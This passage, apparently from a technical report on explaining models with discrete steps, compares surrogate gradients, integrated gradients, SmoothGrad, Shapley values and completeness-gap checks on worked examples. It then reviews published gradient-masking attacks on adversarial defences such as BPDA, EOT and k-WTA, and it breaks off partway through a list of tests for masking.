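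*Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) proves that, for a randomly sampled choice, the average STE gradient is a first-order approximation of the true gradient. The STE replaces the real difference in output between two options with an estimate from the tangent line at one of them. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the estimator is unbiased if the loss is linear in each unit separately, but this assumption inevitably fails in multi-layer networks. *Disentangling Where and When* is unusual among explanation methods in deriving a bound on the bias of its own STE. The bias is smallest when the frame-selection model is confident or the candidate frames look alike, because the soft and hard versions of the clip are then nearly the same.

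Adding noise to every layer does not restore the exact equivalence. The chain rule multiplies one factor per layer, and these factors depend on one another because each layer's spikes depend on those of the layer before. The average of a product of dependent factors generally differs from the product of their averages. Gygax and Zenke find partial support for surrogates in stochastic automatic differentiation, a framework for programs with random discrete steps. It fixes one random run of the network, smooths each unit given the spikes that reached it in that run, and can then average over many runs. If the surrogate is as steep as the smoothing, the result equals that of surrogate backpropagation. But the version of the framework that works with backpropagation is biased, and the match holds for a network whose neurons fire at random. A deterministic network has only one run per input, and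 the surrogate would need infinite steepness to match it.

To see how bad the resulting error can be, Gygax and Zenke built a small network with smooth but very steep units, so that a true gradient existed for comparison. Writing σ_β(a) for σ(βa), the network is

g = σ₁₀₀(wx)

h₁ = σ₁₀₀(v₁g), h₂ = σ₁₀₀(v₂g)

y = σ₁₀₀(u₁h₁ + u₂h₂)

The settings are x = 1, w = 0, v₁ = 0.05, v₂ = 0.1, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1. The forward pass gives g = 0.5, h₁ = 0.924, h₂ = 0.993 and y = 0.001. The derivative of y with respect to w is a product of positive numbers and one factor that can have either sign:

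u₁v₁ · σ_β(v₁g)(1 − σ_β(v₁g)) + u₂v₂ · σ_β(v₂g)(1 − σ_β(v₂g))

The true derivative uses β = 100, so the factor is 0.05 × 0.0701 − 0.1 × 0.00665 = +0.0028. The surrogate uses β = 25 in the backward pass, so the factor becomes 0.05 × 0.2271 − 0.1 × 0.1731 = −0.0060. Multiplying by the other factors gives a true slope of about +0.7 and a surrogate gradient of about −3.0.

The unit h₂ is already close to its maximum of 1, so when g increases, h₁ rises more than h₂ and the output goes up. The backward pass uses a flatter curve, on which both units are still far from their maximum. Because the connection into h₂ has twice the weight, the surrogate calculation predicts that h₂ will rise more and push the output down.

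Gygax and Zenke differentiate with respect to a weight, but the same reversal can occur for an input. Only the product wx enters the network, so setting the weight to 1 and the input to 0 leaves every unit's value unchanged, and the derivative with respect to x equals the one just calculated. (In the original setting the input gradient would be 0, because the chain rule multiplies it by w = 0.) An auditor would then conclude that raising the input lowers the output. But any increase from x = 0 raises the output, and at x = 0.01 it has already gone from 0.001 to 0.079. The negative sign has some basis in the function's wider shape, because lowering x to −0.1 also raises the output, to about 0.5.

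One hand-picked example cannot show how common such reversals are in trained networks. It does confirm Bengio and colleagues' 2013 warning that the STE has the right sign for a single layer of neurons but may not when the gradient passes through more hidden layers.

### A gradient that belongs to no function

A biased gradient might still be the exact gradient of some other function, such as a smoothed version of the network. Gygax and Zenke tested this by moving the network's parameters around a circle and integrating the surrogate gradient along the way. Integrating a function's gradient along a path gives the difference between the function's values at the two ends, so the integral around a closed loop must be zero. The true gradient of the smooth network did integrate to zero, but the surrogate gradient did not, even with finer steps. The surrogate gradient was therefore not the gradient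 of any function.

Their loop ran through the weights, but the same thing can happen when the inputs change. Let f = round(x₁) · x₂. With the STE, the gradient is (x₂, round(x₁)). Consider moving from (0, 0) to (0.4, 1) and adding up the slopes:

- Raising x₁ first contributes 0 because x₂ is 0, and raising x₂ then contributes 0 because round(0.4) is 0. The total is 0.
- Raising x₂ first contributes 0 because round(0) is 0, and raising x₁ then contributes 0.4 because x₂ is now 1. The total is 0.4.

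No function can rise by both 0 and 0.4 between the same two points. The deployed output is 0 at both.

We can infer a problem for attributions that add up gradients along a path, such as integrated gradients, although Gygax and Zenke did not test any. The proof that these attributions sum to the change in output, a property called completeness, assumes that the gradients along the path all belong to one function. A surrogate's gradients may not, so the total can depend on the path as well as its endpoints. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (0.4, 1), integrated gradients with the STE assigns 0.2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, although the output never changes. The total can also be correct by luck. For the input (1, 1), the same method assigns ½ to each feature, and the sum matches the real change of 1.

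Some of the literature still describes surrogate gradients as if they were the gradients of an actual function. For instance, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) presents the training of spiking networks as gradient descent on a "virtual surrogate loss", a phrase it attributes to Neftci and colleagues. That description can be right in special cases. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, studies a two-layer network with 0-or-1 units, a fixed output layer and first-layer weights that all start at zero. If the network is wide enough, training with the identity STE follows a convex loss exactly. But this loss differs from the network's own, and the match holds along the path the weights take from that starting point. Ying notes that in general the STE gradient is neither a gradient nor a subgradient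 (a valid slope at a kink) of the network's training loss.

Using the smooth function in both passes gives the exact gradient of the smooth model. Nicholson (2026), in *Sharpness Aware Surrogate Training for Spiking Neural Networks*, trains spiking networks this way and then tests how well the result transfers to hard spikes. This restores completeness and path independence, but the attributions describe the smooth model. Their relevance to the deployed model depends on how closely the two models respond to the same changes. Similar outputs don't guarantee this, because functions that are arbitrarily close can have arbitrarily different derivatives, as Niculae and colleagues point out. For example, x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11.

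### Training success and input attributions

The surrogate an auditor finds in a model's code is usually there because it trained the model well. Gygax and Zenke, for example, used surrogates to train spiking networks that recognised spoken digits with about 85 percent test accuracy. But training a model well does not guarantee that a surrogate's gradient will also explain it well.

Very different surrogates can produce nearly the same model, which is a reason to resist this conclusion. Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024), in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, prove this for a large class of surrogates for rounded weights. The forward pass uses only the rounded weight, so the surrogate affects the model only by changing when the underlying weight crosses a rounding boundary. Different surrogates move the weight through the intervals between boundaries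 at different speeds, but adjusting the initial weights and the learning rate can almost cancel the difference. These adjustments are unnecessary with Adam, a popular training algorithm that rescales its own steps.

Schoenbauer and colleagues compared the STE with a more elaborate surrogate on networks with 2-bit weights. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, both versions reached 97.1 percent validation accuracy and agreed on 98 percent of the rounded weights. On ImageNet, a much larger image set, the accuracies were 69.8 and 68.8 percent, but only 69 percent of the weights agreed. Changing the learning rate by 1 percent left 76 percent in agreement. These figures are for standard gradient descent with the adjustments. The ImageNet results are therefore better evidence that the two surrogates perform similarly than that they train networks in nearly the same way.

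The proof assumes a small learning rate and a surrogate slope that never reaches zero. The clipped STE violates the second assumption, though Schoenbauer and colleagues argue separately that their conclusion extends to such cases. More importantly for attribution, they state that they do not address rounded activations, which are the only rounded values that need a surrogate in an input gradient. The proof therefore does not guarantee that two surrogates for activations will produce similar attributions. It does show that good training results cannot identify one surrogate as the correct one, since many others would have produced similar results.

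Spiking networks provide more direct evidence, because there the surrogate replaces the derivative of an activation. In *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, Van den Berghe, Stroobants and colleagues (2025) varied the steepness from 1 to 100 in a four-layer network. They measured the cosine similarity between gradients, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. As the surrogate became shallower, its similarity to the steepest version fell towards 0 in the deeper network, so the shallowest and steepest surrogates gave almost perpendicular gradients. Yet steepness made little difference in supervised training, where the network learned to imitate recorded actions. In reinforcement learning, where it learned from rewards, shallow or gradually steepened surrogates improved performance by a factor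 of 2.1. Van den Berghe and colleagues attribute this to the extra noise, which helped the network explore. The experiment doesn't show which surrogate would explain an input best, because it compared gradients for weights and the steepest surrogate is only a stand-in for a true gradient.

Supervised training can tolerate this because it takes many small steps over many examples, and the other steps can offset one in the wrong direction. The theory of the STE also relies on averages. As Ying recounts, Yin and colleagues proved for a small network with normally distributed inputs that a suitable STE gradient, averaged over the data, is positively correlated with the gradient of the average loss. That loss has a useful gradient even though the loss on each example is piecewise constant, because averaging over inputs smooths out the jumps. In *Beyond Discreteness*, Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025)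 extended the analysis to finite samples. They proved, again for normally distributed inputs, that a number of samples proportional to the square of the data's dimension is enough for the averaged weights to converge to the best solution. In their experiments, the STE failed on other kinds of data unless they added a normalization step. An attribution uses the gradient at one input, once, so errors in that gradient are not averaged out.

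Errors in the STE gradient measurably reduce accuracy even in training. Yang and Aamodt, who work with rounded weights, conjecture that the STE is mostly accurate but occasionally points the wrong way. Their method shifts the weights a small distance forwards and backwards along a direction that mixes the STE gradient with random noise, and runs the rounded model at both points. The difference in loss determines how far to move along that direction. If the STE direction is perpendicular to the gradient of the smoothed loss, its contribution shrinks to zero. At the same number of training steps, this raised the accuracy of two small image models by 1 to 8 percent compared with the STE alone, but required two extra forward passes per step. An auditor can similarly shift an input both ways along the surrogate gradient and check whether the deployed model's output changes as the gradient predicts.

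## Choosing an attribution score when the output moves in jumps

Attribution scores that agree on a linear model can differ widely when the output moves in jumps. The function

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 · round(x₁) + x₂

is simple enough to work out every score by hand. At the input (0.6, 0.3), x₁ rounds to 1 and the output is 2.3. At the baseline (0, 0) the output is 0, so a complete attribution has to divide up 2.3. Setting x₁ back to 0 lowers the output by 2.0, and setting x₂ back to 0 lowers it by 0.3.

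### What the gradient scores return

The exact gradient is (0, 1), because f is flat in x₁ around 0.6 and has slope 1 in x₂. Gradient times input is therefore (0, 0.3). Integrated gradients gives the same result, since the gradient is (0, 1) everywhere on the path except where x₁ crosses 0.5. Neither score includes the jump of 2.0, which is 87 percent of the output difference.

With the STE, the gradient is (2, 1) everywhere and integrated gradients gives (1.2, 0.3). These scores add up to 1.5, which is the output difference for the smoothed function 2x₁ + x₂. This function is the average of f under uniform rounding noise. At x₁ = 0.6 it has risen by only 60 percent of a step, while the deployed function has risen by the full step, so the STE score for x₁ is too low. At x₁ = 0.4 the score is too high, because the STE assigns 0.8 to x₁ even though setting x₁ to 0 would not change the deployed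 output.

Refinements of integrated gradients don't necessarily help. Walker and colleagues weight each gradient on the path by how fast the output is changing there, so that flat stretches count for less. In this example the weight is 0.3 wherever it is defined, and the scores are (0, 0.09). Their sampling scheme finds the jump by first running the model at evenly spaced points and then concentrating the gradient evaluations where the output rose most. With 50 points and 50 evaluations, about 44 evaluations fall in the interval that contains the jump, but each returns the gradient (0, 1). Their proof assumes that the output is continuous and differentiable along the path.

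### Why SmoothGrad misses the jump

As with round(x) alone, SmoothGrad averages gradients that all miss the jump, so it returns (0, 1) at any noise level. Averaging the outputs first and then differentiating gives a different answer. The table is for normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

| σ | SmoothGrad score for x₁ | Slope of the average output in x₁ | Rise in the average output as x₁ goes from 0 to 0.6 |
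|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.0001 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.95 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 4.8 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.20 |

The slope of 4.8 comes from the noisy copies that cross 0.5 when x₁ rises. With σ = 0.1, raising x₁ by 0.01 moves about 2.3 percent of the copies across. Each of them gains 2.0, so the average output rises by 0.046, or 4.6 per unit of x₁. Raising x₁ by only 0.001 moves about 0.24 percent across, and the average rises by 0.0048, or 4.8 per unit. Smaller increases move fewer copies across, but the rate of change of each crossing copy (2.0 divided by the increase) is proportionally larger, so the average rate settles at 4.8.

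SmoothGrad takes the limit for each copy separately, then averages. Any copy that is not exactly at 0.5 stops crossing once the increase is small enough, so its derivative is 0. The order of averaging and taking the limit matters here because the rates of the crossing copies have no upper bound. In a ReLU network, the output changes at a bounded rate when a copy crosses a kink, so the contribution of the crossing copies shrinks to zero as their share does, and both orders give the same answer.

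*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, gives absolute continuity as the condition for exchanging the two operations. Roughly, this means that adding up a function's slopes recovers its changes. The ReLU meets this condition, but the step function doesn't. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which concerns networks that split a language model's internal activity into separate features, derives the term that pointwise gradients leave out. This term is an integral over the surface where the jump occurs, and it depends on the probability density there. In the example, the surface is the line x₁ = 0.5, and the slope is the height of the jump times the density of the noisy copies on that line, 2.0 × 2.42 = 4.84.

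Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues describe the same problem in simulated robots, where contact between objects causes jumps (*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, 2022). They point out that the averaged gradient of a step function has zero variance, so an auditor who judges an estimate by its variance across samples would trust this one completely.

Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the averaged gradient correct in theory but hardly more useful. Suppose the output rises by 2.0 over a ramp 0.001 wide, centred on x₁ = 0.5. The slope on the ramp is 2,000, and with σ = 0.1 about one noisy copy in 400 lands there. SmoothGrad with 50 copies returns 0 for x₁ about 89 percent of the time, and 40 or more otherwise. The estimator is correct on average, but almost every batch of samples gives the same wrong answer, which Suh and colleagues call empirical bias.

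The slope of the average output can be estimated without any gradients. For standard normal noise Z, it equals the average of

[f(x + σZ) − f(x)] · Z/σ

With σ = 0.1, about 16 percent of the copies fall below 0.5, where the output drops by 2.0, and these copies account for almost all of the slope of 4.8. Suh and colleagues prove that such estimates remain unbiased at jumps. However, the estimates need many runs. In this example, the standard error is still about 0.4 after 1,000 runs.

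Even a precise estimate of this slope does not measure how much the input contributed to the output. Multiplying the slope by the input gives 4.8 × 0.6 ≈ 2.9, which is more than the whole jump. Integrating the slope along the path gives the values in the last column of the table, which approach the true value of 2.0 as the noise shrinks.

### Scores that include the jump

Merrill and colleagues use a similar limit in Generalized Integrated Gradients, their method for explaining lending models for which integrated gradients fails. The method replaces each jump with a ramp, integrates the gradient, and takes the limit as the ramp gets steeper. In the example, the ramp depends only on x₁, so x₁ gets all the credit for the jump. In practice, the program finds the points where the path crosses a threshold, credits each jump to the variable that has the threshold, and applies ordinary integrated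 gradients in between, so it doesn't need to build any ramps. The path in the example crosses x₁ = 0.5 five-sixths of the way along, and the scores are (2.0, 0.3), which add up to 2.3.

The method suits decision trees because each of their thresholds applies to one input feature. In a quantized or spiking network, a rounded value or a spike usually depends on many inputs, so the boundary where the output jumps runs at an angle to the input axes. Merrill and colleagues' uniqueness proof does not cover such boundaries. They acknowledge that different sequences of continuous approximations to the same jump can allocate credit differently.

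A path can also cross several thresholds at the same point. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) describes the rule for this case, which divides the jump among the features by their Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature switches to its new value, over every order in which the features could switch. Suppose an output is 2 if x₁ and x₂ both exceed 0.5 and 0 otherwise. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features cross together and each gets 1. The output is also 2 at (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), but the attributions are different. On the straight path to (1.01, 1), x₁ crosses slightly earlier, which doesn't change the output, and x₂ then gets the full 2. On the path to (1, 1.01), x₂ crosses first and x₁ gets the full 2.

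Shapley values can also be computed for the whole input by switching each feature from its baseline value to its actual one. This gives each feature a score of 1 at all three inputs, and scores of (2.0, 0.3) in the main example. The method uses only the model's outputs, so it still works when they jump. The main problem is the amount of computation, because an exact calculation runs the model on every subset of the features. Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible beyond 20 features, and larger problems require randomly sampling the orders in which features are switched.

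DeepLIFT needs less computation. It works backwards through a network, replacing each instantaneous slope with the ratio of the actual changes between baseline and input. For the rounding step this ratio would be (1 − 0)/(0.6 − 0) = 1.67, so x₁ would receive 2 × 1.67 × 0.6 = 2.0. However, the chain rule does not hold for such ratios in general, as Sundararajan and colleagues explain, so DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

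### The completeness gap as a check

An auditor who can run the deployed function can measure how much of the output difference an attribution leaves out:

gap = f(x) − f(x′) − (sum of the attributions)

The gap is 2.0 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.8 for integrated gradients with the STE. Both f(x) and f(x′) must come from the deployed function. If the auditor takes them from the smooth function behind the surrogate, the STE gap is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 and the attribution passes.

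Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check for a different purpose, to find out whether the sum that approximates the integral has enough steps, and they advise adding steps if the totals disagree. More steps do not help with a jump, because the gap in the example is still 2.0 after a million. Doubling the number of steps, and then doubling it again, can therefore help identify the cause of a gap. A gap that shrinks towards zero comes from the approximation, while one that levels off points to a jump, a surrogate gradient or a very steep ramp. With 300 steps, neighbouring values of x₁ are 0.002 apart, so the sum could completely miss a ramp 0.001 wide.

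The auditor can also locate the jump by dividing the path into segments and computing a gap for each one, which takes about one forward pass per segment. With ten equal segments and exact gradients, the ninth has a gap of 2.0 and the others have none. The auditor can then compare the model's internal values at the two ends of that segment to see which rounding step, spike or selection changed.

The total gap can be 0 even when attribution errors are present, because the errors can cancel. For 2 · round(x₁) − 2 · round(x₂) at (0.6, 0.8), the output difference and every exact gradient are 0, so the gap is also 0. But resetting x₁ alone lowers the output by 2, and resetting x₂ alone raises it by 2. Computing the gap separately for each segment of the path reveals both jumps, because the path crosses them at different points. At (0.6, 0.6), the path crosses both jumps at the same point, so no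 division into segments can separate them.

A gap of zero does not show that the credit went to the right features either. An auditor who rescales the scores (0, 0.3) to add up to 2.3 gets (0, 2.3), which closes the gap by giving x₂ all the credit for the jump in x₁. In other cases, the right division is a matter of judgement. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the minimum of x₁ and x₂ at (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the path, while Shapley values give each feature ½. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues describe a preference for either as somewhat subjective. A small gap is therefore only weak evidence for an attribution, although a large gap is good evidence against it.

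### Whether an explanation should reproduce the jump

A score that includes the jump is also discontinuous. Resetting x₁ to 0 changes the output by 2.0 when x₁ = 0.51 but has no effect when x₁ = 0.49. Researchers disagree about whether this discontinuity is a defect.

In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) argue that a faithful explanation should reflect discontinuities in the model and be stable only where the model is. They say complaints about unstable gradients come mainly from work on images and text, where researchers create neighbouring inputs by masking whole pixels or words and where models can themselves be discontinuous. In credit scoring, for example, a smoothed explanation could give almost the same attribution scores to two applicants on either side of a cut-off, although the lender accepted one and refused the other.

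However, Potyka and colleagues wrote their formal definitions with differentiable classifiers in mind, and the definitions do not guarantee this result when the output jumps. For a step function, a local definition is satisfied by the score that misses the jump. Under their definition, a positive score is locally faithful if the output strictly rises with the feature within some small neighbourhood. The output is flat from x₁ = 0.5 to x₁ = 1.5, so a score of 2.0 at x₁ = 0.6 fails this test. The gradient's score of 0 passes even the stronger version, which requires a zero score to mean no local effect.

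Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues argue in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) that a weather forecasting system becomes less dependable if routine variation in its inputs changes the explanation while the forecast stays much the same. They measure an explanation's stability as 1/(1 + drift), where drift is the average change in the explanation under small disturbances, so a perfectly stable explanation scores 1. They present this index as a complement to faithfulness.

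The rounding example shows why the two need to stay separate. Its exact gradient is (0, 1) almost everywhere, so it gets a perfect 1 for stability but misses the jump. At x₁ = 0.51, disturbing x₁ by up to 0.05 either way makes the removal score drop from 2.0 to 0 in 40 percent of cases, which gives a drift of 0.8 and an index of 0.56. That low index correctly indicates that the output is unstable too. Instability is a stronger objection when the explanation changes but the output doesn't, as when the path method moved all the credit between x₁ and x₂ while the output stayed at 2.

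Some researchers smooth explanations to obtain guarantees. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) averages over noisy inputs to certify individual pixels in an attribution map against small input changes. A certificate of stability doesn't establish that the map is right, so faithfulness needs a separate test. The paper tests it by deleting the top certified pixels and recording how far the model's confidence falls. The attribution methods LRP and RISE produced the steepest initial drops.

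In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far smoothing moves an explanation from the original model's gradient. They treat a smoothed explanation as the gradient of an implicit surrogate model, and define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the surrogate's gradient and the original model's, summed over the data. Because the surrogate is usually inaccessible, they estimate the gap from the change in "expected frequency", a measure of the fine detail in an attribution map. For a ReLU network trained on a small image set, the plain gradient had an expected frequency of 0.390 in their units. SmoothGrad reduced it to 0.286, for an estimated gap of 0.104, while integrated gradients left it nearly unchanged at 0.396.

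They then trained the network with a smoother activation function in place of the ReLU. Its plain gradient had an expected frequency of only 0.202, and applying SmoothGrad changed this by 0.005. The plain gradient has no explanation gap by definition, so these simpler maps are exact gradients of the network that would run.

The experiments support smoothing the model instead of the explanation when the model is continuous, but the explanation gap is a poor measure of attribution quality when the output jumps. In the rounding example, the plain gradient (0, 1) has a gap of zero by definition. SmoothGrad would also have a gap of zero, because it returns the plain gradient unchanged on this function. The STE gradient (2, 1) is at a squared distance of 4 from the plain gradient at every input, even though it at least shows that x₁ affects the output.

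*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also changes the model. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, made the attribution maps sparser but could make them less stable. Adding a smoothing step to the network's internal feature maps improved stability, and a pixel-removal test showed no loss of faithfulness. If the smoothing step stays in the deployed network, the model changes along with the explanation. Developers can do this, but an outside auditor who has to examine a system as it stands cannot.

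Which attribution score looks better can also depend on the test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that established measures rank the same pair of explanations differently. One such measure, infidelity, is the average squared error when the scores are used to predict how the output responds to input changes. Another, comprehensiveness, is the drop in output after removing the highest-ranked features. In the rounding example, the exact gradient has an infidelity of 0 for changes in x₁ of up to 0.05, which is lower than the STE's. But the STE does better on comprehensiveness because it ranks x₁ first, and removing x₁ lowers the output by 2.0, while removing x₂ lowers it by only 0.3.

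For an audit of a particular decision, Potyka and colleagues have the better argument, because the deployed function made that decision with the jump in place. The auditor can address the concern about stability by reporting how close the input is to the jump. "x₁ contributes 2.0, and would contribute nothing if it were 0.1 lower" is more informative than a smoothed score of 1.2. A smoothed score is appropriate for auditing average behaviour under realistic noise, provided the report states the noise level.

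### Which score answers which question

Attribution scores often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which method is correct is usually the wrong question, because the methods make different comparisons. The table matches each comparison to a score for the rounding example.

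| What the auditor wants to know | Score to use | Result for (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| The effect of a change too small to cross a jump, per unit | Exact gradient | (0, 1) |
| The effect on the average output under noise with σ = 0.1, per unit | Gradient of the smoothed function, estimated from outputs | (4.8, 1) |
| Each feature's share of the difference from the baseline, if every threshold applies to a single feature | Generalized Integrated Gradients | (2.0, 0.3) |
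| The same share, for any system the auditor can run | Shapley values | (2.0, 0.3) |
| The effect of resetting one feature to its baseline value | Removal and a rerun | (2.0, 0.3) |
| How the smooth function behind the surrogate differs from its own baseline output | Integrated gradients with the STE | (1.2, 0.3) |

Three of the scores agree here only because f is a sum of separate functions of x₁ and x₂. If the output is 2 when both features exceed 0.5 and 0 otherwise, resetting either feature at (1, 1) lowers it by 2, so the removal scores add up to 4, while the Shapley values are 1 each and add up to 2. The removal score is right for checking whether a single feature could have changed the decision, and Shapley values are better for dividing responsibility between the two features.

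## Testing for gradient masking: lessons from adversarial defences

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine papers on defences against adversarial examples from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine argued that their defences resisted white-box attacks, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking, which only makes gradients useless to the attacker. New attacks circumvented six of these seven completely and one partially, while staying within each paper's limits on input changes.

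These papers report accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker alters them. This number can be high because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak, and the number alone doesn't show which. An auditor who searches a model for failures and finds none has the same problem.

Masking sometimes develops by accident during training. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from the design of the defence, and they describe three types:

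- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a non-differentiable step or is numerically unstable. Rounding is an example of the first cause, and *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns of it in heavily quantized networks. For the second, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe a defence that ended by computing log(exp(y)). On paper this is just y, but in floating-point arithmetic its gradient is unstable.
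- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the input or the network, so the gradient from one run describes only that run. One defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers called an attack over many random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over such choices, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), and accuracy fell from 32.8 percent to 0.
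- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network many times in sequence. The chain rule then multiplies so many factors that the product becomes negligible or enormous. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up an image before classifying it, fell from a claimed 46 percent to 9.

EOT assumes that the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average. As with SmoothGrad, this assumption fails when individual runs contain jumps. For defences that were both random and non-differentiable, Athalye and colleagues therefore combined EOT with a second technique, BPDA.

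The two defences that did not rely on masking used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not reduce their accuracy below the reported levels. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47 percent accuracy under attack.

### Thermometer encoding and BPDA

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, bit k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to make networks less linear because, according to one theory, linear behaviour causes adversarial examples. But the encoding is a step function, so its derivative is zero between thresholds.

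The designers knew that ordinary gradient descent would not work, so they built their own attack, which searches over the encoded values. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and let it change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The encoded network was 50 percent accurate under this attack, and 80 percent accurate when they also trained it on examples from the attack.

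BPDA (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation) runs the real encoding in the forward pass and replaces it with a similar, differentiable function in the backward pass. For bit k, Athalye and colleagues used

min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

At x = 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06 for the first six bits and 0 for the rest. Rounding these values up recovers the encoding. The paper has them rounded down, which would give all zeros. The slope is 1 for bits that are on and 0 for bits that are off, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of the loss gradients for the first six bits.

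The STE is the special case of BPDA in which the stand-in is the identity. Athalye and colleagues used that version against defences that compress an image or reduce its colour depth, because these steps change the image only slightly.

With BPDA, the accuracy of the encoded network fell from 50 percent to 0 at the same budget, and to 1 percent at half the budget. The accuracy of the adversarially trained version fell from 80 percent to 30, well below the 47 percent of the adversarially trained network without the encoding, so the encoding had made the network easier to attack. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training, which did not prepare the network for a stronger one.

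An inaccurate stand-in can still be useful in a search. For a pixel at 0.68, the only change to its code possible within the budget is that the seventh bit switches on, at 0.7. But the stand-in has a slope of 0 for that bit and a slope of 1 for six bits that cannot change. These slopes would explain the pixel's influence poorly, but the search can still work because it takes many steps and tests each candidate on the real defence. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs extra iterations because the individual steps are inexact.

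Using the stand-in on the forward pass as well as the backward pass made the attack on thermometer encoding many times less effective and the attack on PixelDefend completely ineffective. For thermometer encoding, a likely reason is that the network then receives values such as 0.56 and 0.06, although it was trained only on zeros and ones. The resulting gradient is exact, but it describes the network's response to inputs that the encoding never produces.

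The original evaluation of thermometer encoding contained a warning sign of gradient masking. Adversarial images made for a different network reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to 67 percent, while the designers' own attack, which used the model's weights, left it at 80 percent. Access to the weights should have made the attack stronger, but it seemed to make it weaker.

### k-winners-take-all

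In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) deliberately make gradients useless. Their activation function, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. Suppose it can keep only one of two units, with values 1.00 and 0.99, and the next layer multiplies them by 1 and −1. The output is 1.00, and its gradient with respect to the second unit is 0. Yet if the second unit rises by 0.02, k-WTA keeps it instead of the first, and the output drops to −1.01.

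Xiao and colleagues proved that, in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change in the direction of the input vector almost always changes the set of winners. They knew of the 2018 attacks but did not expect BPDA to work here, because they knew of no suitable smooth stand-in and thought the errors of any stand-in would build up from layer to layer. They describe their network's gradient as undefined, which is true only at the jumps. Between jumps the network is linear and the gradient is exact, but only over a tiny region.

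Tramèr and colleagues circumvented k-WTA and twelve other defences, even though almost all of the original papers had tried attacks designed for their own defence. They first ran a standard PGD attack on the k-WTA network, and it found some adversarial examples, but seemingly by chance. They then plotted the network's loss along a random direction. Within a change of 0.1 percent in the input, the loss stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level and then jumped again.

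A simple loss function shows how exact gradients can mislead an attack on such a surface:

L(x) = 0.03 · ⌊100x⌋ − x

Suppose a model's loss falls with a slope of −1 as the input x increases, but jumps up by 0.03 at every hundredth. Over a whole unit, the jumps add 3 and the slopes subtract 1, so the loss rises by 2. The gradient is −1 everywhere except at the jumps, so an attacker who follows it to raise the loss will lower x, which is the wrong direction. Comparing the loss at more distant points reveals the upward trend. If the loss is smoothed using normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope estimated from such comparisons is very close to 2.

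The successful attack on k-WTA used local averaging of this kind. At each of 100 steps, Tramèr and colleagues drew 20,000 noisy copies of the image, using noise with a standard deviation equal to the perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 13.1 percent, as reported by Xiao and colleagues, to 0, and an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 50.0 percent to 0.16 percent.

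Tramèr and colleagues describe the attack as estimating gradients from finite differences, but their printed formula averages the gradients at the noisy copies. In the example above, averaging gradients would return −1, the wrong direction, and for a model that rounds its output it would return 0. Anyone reusing the attack to audit a model with discrete steps should therefore average differences in the output.

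### Five tests for masking

Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of masking. Four of the tests below compare attacks whose results should come out in a known order, and the third compares an attack with a result that must be achievable. To show how they work, consider a system with the output

f(x) = round(x) − 0.1x

which fails whenever the output exceeds 2.5. The auditor starts from x = 2.3, where the output is 1.77, with a budget of 0.4. Every x above 2.5 causes a failure, so 2.6 is an adversarial example. But the gradient is −0.1, so a gradient attack that tries to raise the output moves x down.

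1. Run a one-step attack and an iterative attack with the same budget. Masking is likely if the one-step attack succeeds more often. The iterative attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably become stuck. In the example, both attacks move x to 1.9 and fail, so this test detects nothing.

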